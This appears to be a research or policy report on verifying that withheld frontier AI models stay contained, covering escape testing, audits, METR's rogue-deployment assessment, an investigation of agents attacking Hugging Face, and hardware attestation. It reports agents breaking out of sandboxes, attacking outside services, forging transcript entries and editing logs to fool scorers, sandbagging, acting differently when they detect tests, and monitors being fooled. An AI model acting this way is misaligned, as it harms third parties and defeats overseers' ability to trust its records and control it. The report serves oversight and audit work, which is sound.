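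The sandbox itself also changes. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because people make mistakes and seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. Repairs are changes too. After OpenAI's rebuild in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. Three straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, by the exact formula.

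The risk can also change during a single run. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on an assessment made at the start of the test. A long-running agent can gain new abilities as it works, and Alabi argues that each time this happens, there should be a new decision about whether to continue.

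OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, and it wants to move towards continuous attacks by agents. It is also adding automated probes that check whether controls still work. These plans are sensible, and a verifier would learn much more from a dated record of such tests than from a single certificate.

Continuous testing finds a gap faster when the gap is easier for agents to use. With 300 independent test runs a day, a gap that lets out 1% of agents has a 95% chance of being found on the first day. A gap that lets out one agent in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of being found each day, and about a 50% chance of being found within 23 days. If the developer is also running 20,000 ordinary agents a day in the same environment, one of them will probably get out before testing finds the gap.

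### Models that recognise a test

Many safety tests check whether a model will break a rule without being told to. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with o3, an older OpenAI model. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers edited the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence that it affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

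Reasoning about oversight can matter even when a model doesn't conclude that it is in a test. OpenAI calls this wider range of reasoning "metagaming". It includes cases where a model obeys because a monitor might catch it disobeying.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted vulnerable services nearby that the models were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those services in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted services and that observing no attacks doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

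Astra also often detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research found references to being in an evaluation in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

There is some evidence that recognising tests doesn't explain the whole improvement. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. However, this filter only catches awareness that a model writes down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found unwritten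 awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness.

Recognising a test may also make a model bolder. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated world where the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. (A tester who had made only 100 runs at that lower rate would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing.)

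Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their assigned targets.

Clean test results can be hard to interpret. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR added that testing before release can't settle this question. Anthropic has also become less confident. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after the recent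 incidents in hacking tests.

### Testing what a model can do

A sandbox should contain a model regardless of what the model intends. On this view, testers should measure whether the model can escape, not whether it would choose to. Marchand and colleagues tested this ability by telling the agent to escape. An agent given that instruction can know it is being tested without invalidating the result, as long as it tries.

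Testing can prove that a model is able to escape its sandbox, but not that it is unable to, because the model may not try. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this.

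## What can an outside auditor establish?

Sandbox tests show only what a running model can reach. Information about who has logins, where the weights are and how many copies exist comes from records the developer keeps. In an audit, an outside party examines a company's systems and practices using information the public can't see.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of such audits for the developers of the most advanced models. It warns that an auditor's findings can be correct for what was examined but wrong for the company as a whole. A developer has many versions of a model, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Settings may change after the auditor leaves. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company may protect its public API well but not its stored weights.

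### The steps of an audit

According to Brundage and colleagues, there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing these developers. An auditor must therefore first translate "sandboxed" into specific claims that records could contradict. For example, an auditor can check the claim that "between 1 March and 31 May, no account outside the attached list sent a request to any version of the model", but "we control access tightly" is too vague to check.

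The auditor's contract should specify which dates, model versions and sites the audit covers. The sites should include those of contractors and cloud providers, since outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor.

The auditor then asks for documents. Each of the four claims needs different ones.

| Claim | Records that would support it | A way to test them |
|---|---|---|
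| Access | Contracts, lists of approved users, login and request logs, staff lists from partners and vendors | Match every account that used the model to an approved person |
| Isolation | Network rules and their change history, sandbox configurations, traffic logs, alerts and incident reports | Try to reach the internet from inside a working sandbox |
| Custody | Storage locations, permissions on the weight files, logs of reads and transfers, encryption-key records | Try to open the files from an account without permission |
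| Completeness | Register of snapshots and derived models, records of training runs and chip use, backup and deletion records | Search storage and running jobs for copies missing from the register |

Nobody can read all of this, so auditors check a sample. How well that works depends on how common the problem is. If carelessness has left 5% of accounts without proper approval, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if intruders control three accounts out of 3,000, even a sample of 300 has only a 27% chance of including any of them.

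A computer can compare every account on an access list with the approved names, so auditors don't need to sample. This check won't detect a lent login, because the account belongs to an approved person.

Interviews help because staff don't always follow written policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview people in several functions and compare their accounts with the documents. The auditor should choose whom to meet, because a company's leaders may not know what their staff have seen, as happened at OpenAI.

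Auditors test the records themselves in two directions. In a warehouse, an auditor picks items from the stock list and looks for them on the shelves, to see whether the listed goods exist. The auditor also picks items off the shelves and looks for them on the list, to see whether the list is complete.

An auditor of a withheld model can inspect storage systems and running computers. Finding a registered snapshot where the developer says it is supports the custody claim. Searching a randomly chosen storage system for unregistered files big enough to be weights, and finding none, supports the claim that the register is complete, but only for systems the developer has revealed. The search would not find weights that an employee had carried out of a data centre on a USB stick, which Brundage and colleagues give as an example of a small action with large consequences.

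Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want it to state what the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, how much assurance the opinion offers, and how the auditor reached each conclusion. The developer may correct factual errors, and the auditor records the developer's objections. The company's board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

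An honest audit opinion on a withheld model would probably give stronger assurance on some points than on others. An auditor might be able to report that no unlisted account used the model in a given three months, and that the network rules matched the developer's description on the days of the test, but would have to add that the audit relied on the developer for the list of copies.

### Four levels of assurance

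Readers of an auditor's opinion need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Duration | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
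| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; records of chip use; interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

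At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They can find obvious problems, such as a safeguard that fails, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They can catch negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment if their monitoring works and at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They intend AAL-4 for such a party, and suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they judged AAL-3 very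 difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The audit levels considered feasible in 2026 therefore address a developer's mistakes, not its lies. Someone who already believes the developer is honest can learn a lot from an AAL-2 audit, but someone who doubts it will learn much less, especially about whether the company has disclosed all its systems, because auditors at both lower levels would miss any it hadn't.

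AAL-3 would help auditors detect large undisclosed training runs, because they could check whether enough of the company's chips were unaccounted for to train another model. But copying a finished model takes almost no computing, so this check wouldn't reveal a hidden copy.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month, sets out a narrower set of levels based on what outsiders need to judge whether a model is dangerous. At Access Level 1, evaluators can query the model, read its written reasoning and switch off its filters. At Level 2, they can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. At Level 3, they can also see and change the model's internal calculations.

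Levels 1 and 2 give auditors at least 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and Level 3 gives them more. In practice, outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo Research had three days with Astra. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think Level 2 is clearly feasible for companies, because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the added risk.

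The three levels give roughly the same access to the model as AAL-1, AAL-2 and AAL-3, but differ from them in how much an outsider learns about the company. Even at Level 3, the internal access rules for employees are the only item on Charnock and colleagues' list that directly concerns who inside the company can access a withheld model. An evaluator could inspect every calculation the model makes and still not know how many copies of it exist. Deep access to a model gives evaluators good evidence about how dangerous it is, but very little about whether it is sandboxed.

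### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of a trial assessment of whole companies rather than single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

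The assessment examined whether AI agents working inside these companies between 16 February and 16 March could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would make a developer's completeness claim false, because staff asked to list everything running would unknowingly leave it out.

METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. To judge the means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

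METR drew its evidence on motive from incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and from cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The METR researcher who tested monitoring from inside Anthropic played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's private notes and brainstorming. If they had, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models do most of their hard thinking in writing, so METR concluded that the monitors would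 be very hard for them to beat.

METR concluded that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved. The finding is about what agents could have done, not anything they were known to have done.

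The reassuring part of that finding depends on the company actively investigating. OpenAI was slow to respond when its agents accessed the internet despite being forbidden to, which shows that an investigation may start late.

METR also relied on the companies' statements for some of its evidence. It thought that monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look legible. The exercise seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 as defined in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because METR looked well beyond a single model but could not verify everything it was told.

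### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by Wijk and colleagues covered much less ground in far more detail. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions. One question came from OpenAI, which wanted to know whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. (It had, because many of the tasks were impossible, and this drove agents to look for ways to cheat.)

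OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the agreement barred them from assessing how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. A verifier checking an isolation claim would want to assess all three.

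They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which they valued at roughly $400,000. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an entire AAL-1 audit would cost about that much.

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent wrote and did, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and all 1.2 million of the board's entries, but the full set came late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

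OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, Wijk and colleagues tested how complete the selection was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and at first they could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

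For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen to include every agent whose record in the relevant week mentioned the message board's location. With these added, the investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. This means, with 95% confidence, that agents missing from the set wrote at most about 4.7% of the messages.

The investigators didn't have to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete, because they could compare them with a second record, much as a warehouse auditor checks that items on the shelf appear on the inventory list. This is a good model for audits of completeness, although the investigators still depended on OpenAI for the second record.

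The auditors learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. If the work had ended after the second visit, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would not have mentioned the falsified records.

Volume was another problem, since the roughly 1,300 transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each. If they averaged three million, someone reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a hundred working years to finish them. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

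These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project under a harmless label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught them. They also worried that reading about colluding agents might make Sol more inclined to collude.

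A model from another developer would have removed the most obvious conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its raw transcripts. Those transcripts contained details OpenAI later cut from the public report to protect its intellectual property. Auditors of any large AI system will probably face the same choice, because the records are already too long for people to read.

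### When the audited system can alter its own logs

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained forged entries. In an early method, agents added false text to the output of a real command. Later, they hid the real output or ran a different command from the one shown in the transcript. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they aimed to fool the test's automated scorer rather than human investigators. The count is a minimum because the search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, and careful falsification would be harder to spot than a trial run.

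The investigators could recognise the false entries because the agents had left so much other evidence. Their preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts, they wrote openly about what they were doing, and they told one another on the message board when it worked. Agents that also disguised their written reasoning to fool the scorer would have been much harder to catch, but the investigators found no sign of this.

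Many agents also edited or deleted log files in their own working environments. This did not alter the official transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism, as some of the agents realised. But the forged commands and outputs still got into those transcripts. A log that an agent cannot edit can still be wrong if its information comes from a machine the agent controls.

An auditor needs to know who could change each log afterwards and where its contents came from. For checking isolation, traffic records from network equipment outside the sandbox are better evidence than the agent's own transcript. Records from the other end of the connection are better still, because neither the agent nor the developer normally controls them. Hugging Face's own logs, for example, provided a record of the attack that didn't depend on OpenAI.

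If agents can tamper with a log, it may show no escape even when one occurred, just as a developer that often misses leaks may report none when there was one. This makes a clean log weaker evidence that the model stayed contained. A recorded escape is still convincing, because an agent has little reason to invent one.

Gaps in the transcripts are harder to interpret. Most of the transcripts at OpenAI were missing a little activity, often because an agent's working environment had been reset to an earlier state. An auditor who treated every gap as tampering would have accused most of the agents, but ignoring gaps would have made it easy for a dishonest agent to explain away missing activity.

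By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, because the attempts they saw had failed and agents had little reason to try. But they could not rule it out. Copying each message somewhere else as it arrived would have shown whether the board had been changed.

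All of this also applies to a dishonest developer, whose administrators can usually edit more than any agent can. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would require logs that reveal any later alteration, but someone still has to make sure that the entries were true when the system wrote them.

### Access on the developer's terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, Wijk and colleagues could describe the main terms of the arrangement and state whether they thought anything important was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

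The four companies in METR's earlier assessment had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on previous arrangements. The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public disclosure until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

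METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

The reader's point is fair and also applies to the OpenAI investigation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected, because a company with a narrow scope can technically keep a commitment while leaving serious risks unexamined. OpenAI decided which weeks the investigators could study, and the investigators had agreed not to ask about May.

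METR argues that such terms are worth accepting because the alternative may be no access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they were conscious that a bad experience could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They thought the investigation set an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions, and given them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted.

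The course of the investigation partly supports them. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each time they learned things that were worse for the company. On 3 August they sent a proposal for much broader data, and OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would take substantial time. A firm that only wanted a friendly report could have used that as an excuse to stop there, but OpenAI supplied most of what they wanted less than two weeks later.

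But the finding about falsified transcripts depended on OpenAI's decision to issue a third invitation. Voluntary access can show that a developer cooperated when it let people in. To reassure someone who suspects the developer of hiding things, auditors would need a right to return that the developer could not withdraw.

### The security cost of admitting auditors

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit auditors' access. They withhold a model because of what people could do with it, and an auditor who tests it without safeguards could do those things. Each auditor also adds to the number of people with access. Two of the failures in 2026, the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the open internet connections in hacking tests, arose at outside firms that developers had brought in to help.

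Charnock and colleagues describe several ways that evaluators could leak secrets, by accident or on purpose. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. One with full access to the model's internal calculations might even recover some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

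An auditor can check the four claims without using the model much, which avoids some of these dangers, but the auditor will need other sensitive material. Checking a custody claim, for example, requires a list of where the weights are, who can open them and which network rules protect them, which is also the information a thief would most want. Brundage and colleagues compare this with arms control, where the information that would reassure an inspector is often what a country most needs to keep secret.

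Most of the remedies are standard in other industries. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, records of every file opened, escorts and on-site reading rooms. An evaluator can also study a model's internals through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues add background checks and monitored laptops. They also mention audits inside secure hardware, though early trials used only small models.

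These precautions reduce accuracy. Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts on OpenAI's premises and did much of their writing elsewhere. They lost track of which agent had written one passage they quoted. They also couldn't go back to confirm whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment it seemed to have agreed to. Auditors who can't take evidence away need to know before they leave which details their report will need.

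Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the most sensitive information among different auditors, so that no one of them could leak all of it. Separate teams can check access and isolation this way, but the approach works badly for completeness. To find an undeclared copy, one person has to compare the register of models with the storage systems, the running jobs and the transfers to outside firms, which means seeing nearly everything.

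## Can hardware prove what is running?

The developer's administrators control the server and could falsify the settings an auditor sees. Remote attestation instead gets part of the evidence from the processor, which signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key that the server's owner can't read. A verifier in another country can check the signature without visiting the data centre or seeing the weights.

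The statement comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner. Chip makers designed TEEs for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider and don't want the provider to read their data or swap their programs. Using a TEE to check a withheld model is harder, because the developer under suspicion writes the software and often runs the computers too.

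### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

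Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the procedure works on current server processors:

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives its secret key from them. The maker publishes a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. At launch, the machine hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application.
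3. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number together and returns the signed report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the random number against the one just sent, and the hashes against the values that both sides agreed on.

The random number stops a developer from recording a good report in March and sending it again in August. The TEE also creates a new pair of keys each time it starts and includes the public key in the report. The verifier can use that key to open an encrypted connection that should end inside the TEE.

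Agreeing on the right hash takes more work than checking it. A hash doesn't show what the software does, so the verifier needs the source code and a build process that produces exactly the same file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare hashes, and a single honest person who gets a different one can expose a substitution. The verifier can't check the lowest layers this way and has to trust Intel and AMD, which don't publish the code that runs inside their processors.

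### An example with a network policy

Suppose a developer claims that agents in a sandbox can reach only the model's API. The developer gives the verifier a short policy file that allows only the API's address, along with the source code of the firewall that enforces it. The verifier reads both, builds them into a single file and computes its hash, which begins with 7c1e.

The developer starts the firewall inside a TEE on a separate machine between the agents and the network. The verifier sends the random number 48213 and gets back a signed report containing that number and 7c1e, the hash of the agreed firewall and policy. The verifier now knows that a genuine chip has loaded that firewall with that policy.

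On Thursday an engineer adds a line to the policy to let agents download software packages, then restarts the firewall. The next report contains a hash beginning with 03b9, and the check fails. The verifier can't tell from the hash what changed, but knows that the agreed policy is no longer in use and can ask why. A check like this might have caught the internet connection that someone mistakenly left open in Anthropic's hacking tests, if the setting was in one of the files the machine hashed.

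The firewall has to be the only route for traffic leaving the machine. If somebody plugs in a second network cable, the chip will keep signing correct reports about a firewall that traffic can bypass. The firewall also has to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that took over its own machine could switch off a firewall running there.

The code could also change after launch. Trask and colleagues point out that if the software allows remote logins, an administrator could alter the code after the verifier has received the report. They therefore remove remote login and support for a keyboard, mouse and screen.

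Companies already sell similar services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Customers can check the service against that policy.

### Tying a test result to a model

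Attestation can also show whether people are using the version of a model that an auditor tested, because a TEE can hash the weights like any other file.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme built around this. If the model is too large to run in the TEE, the developer first compresses it there, and the TEE signs a record linking the hash of the original weights to the hash of the compressed ones. The developer then sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. When people later use the model, another TEE checks that the weights match the published record before answering, and signs each answer.

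The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to about a quarter of its size and gave it 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without a TEE. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose about 48-fold, from $0.12 to $5.80.

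Most of that increase came from running the model on ordinary processors rather than from attestation. Even without a TEE, this cost 21.7 times as much as running it on the GPU. The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with TEEs to remove much of the cost.

Compression lowered the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The signed score is a reliable record of how the compressed model performed, but readers have to judge how well it represents the original. Likewise, if a compressed model fails to escape a sandbox in a containment test, that is weak evidence that the full model would fail too.

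### Evaluations that keep both sides' secrets

Developers don't want to hand weights to auditors, and auditors don't want developers to see their test questions. If both sides approve the code that a TEE will run, they can each send in their secrets and receive only the result.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this idea by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The researcher running the evaluation wrote the code using made-up stand-ins for the secret material. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and signed the code before a TEE with an Nvidia H100 GPU ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing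 and agreeing on what to run.

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't protect anything that was really confidential.

In 2026, Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the test on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model ran on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The evaluators were AVERI, an auditing research institute, which used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own.

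The technical report discloses the trial's gaps. Gemini's software included proprietary code that Google didn't rewrite for the trial, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything and agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. Google developed the model, operated the computers and took part in the verification.

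These gaps matter little for preventing test questions from accidentally leaking into training data, which was a large part of the purpose, but they matter much more to a verifier who suspects the developer of deception. That verifier would want to rebuild the software independently and check the signatures without Google's help. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that will inform voluntary standards. Those standards might eventually settle what counts as an adequate check.

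An "auditor in a box" would examine a developer's records inside a TEE. The developer and the verifier choose an open-weight language model, write the exact questions it will answer, and sign the plan. The developer then sends encrypted records into the TEE, where the model reads them, and only its answers to the agreed questions come out. For example, one question might be whether any agent connected to an unapproved address in May, with only a yes or a no allowed as the answer. With this setup, the investigators at OpenAI would not have had to rely on one of OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts.

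A dishonest developer could experiment on its own copy of the open model until it found a way to write records that made the model produce the wrong answer. Picking one of several models at random would make this harder. The checking model will also raise false alarms, so the plan needs an appeals process in which the developer can supply more context or propose a further question. If the developer leaves out the log that shows an escape, the box will wrongly report that none occurred. A human auditor would therefore have to examine the wider system, decide which records the box should receive, and return regularly to check that it still receives them.

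### Which AI chips support attestation

Nvidia's TEEs are the best documented of those on AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged them the most relevant for AI governance because they are on the AI chip itself. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100's TEE was the only one of this kind in large-scale use in September 2025, and the direct links between H100s were unprotected. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 13 H100s, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory.

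Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links between GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, examined a server with eight B300 GPUs that the operator can divide into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across all eight GPUs of a B200 server. Together, those eight GPUs have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough for the trillion-weight model.

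The cost in speed depends heavily on the software:

| Task on Blackwell GPUs | Speed lost to the TEE | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Running a model on four or eight GPUs, tuned software | 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a busy model on one GPU, standard software | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Running a model on one GPU, unsuitable standard settings | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
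| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The GPUs compute about as fast as before. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic among the GPUs and between them and the main processor. Standard software sends many small messages and relies on overlapping them, which the encrypted connection doesn't allow. In one test, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by changing a single setting. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reports of a small slowdown, but they publish their bad results too. Their study measures only speed and assumes the TEE is secure.

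Nvidia's Rubin generation extends the protection to a full rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and Nvidia lists it as being in full production. Eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, are adopting Nvidia's TEE technology, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*.

A developer could therefore run a very large withheld model inside TEEs in late 2026 without giving up much speed. Training such a model in TEEs is harder because the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. Trask and colleagues describe protected clusters of many machines as a next step.

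When a TEE covers several GPUs, part of the evidence is missing. On the B300 server, the operator's software sets up the network that connects the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer can't verify this software or the routes it has chosen for the traffic. If the developer operates the server, the verifier has to trust the developer about both.

### Identified software can still have flaws

A matching hash shows that the agreed software has loaded, but people still have to read and test that software to find out whether it is secure. If an approved component has a zero-day, a correctly attested sandbox can still leak. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in an internal service they had permission to use, so the hashes could have matched throughout.

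To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sandbox depends on 50 approved components, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the model can find and use. The chance that at least one contains such a flaw is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Attestation doesn't lower this figure. Removing 40 of the components would lower it to about 18%, so a verifier should check how much software the sandbox contains as well as whether its hash is right.

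Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain advanced models. If a model altered its sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the system would shut down. But the procedure they describe hashes software as it loads, so it would miss later changes unless the system kept measuring the software. Even continuous measurement might miss a model that sent data out through a flaw in an approved program, because the model wouldn't have to alter the program's files.

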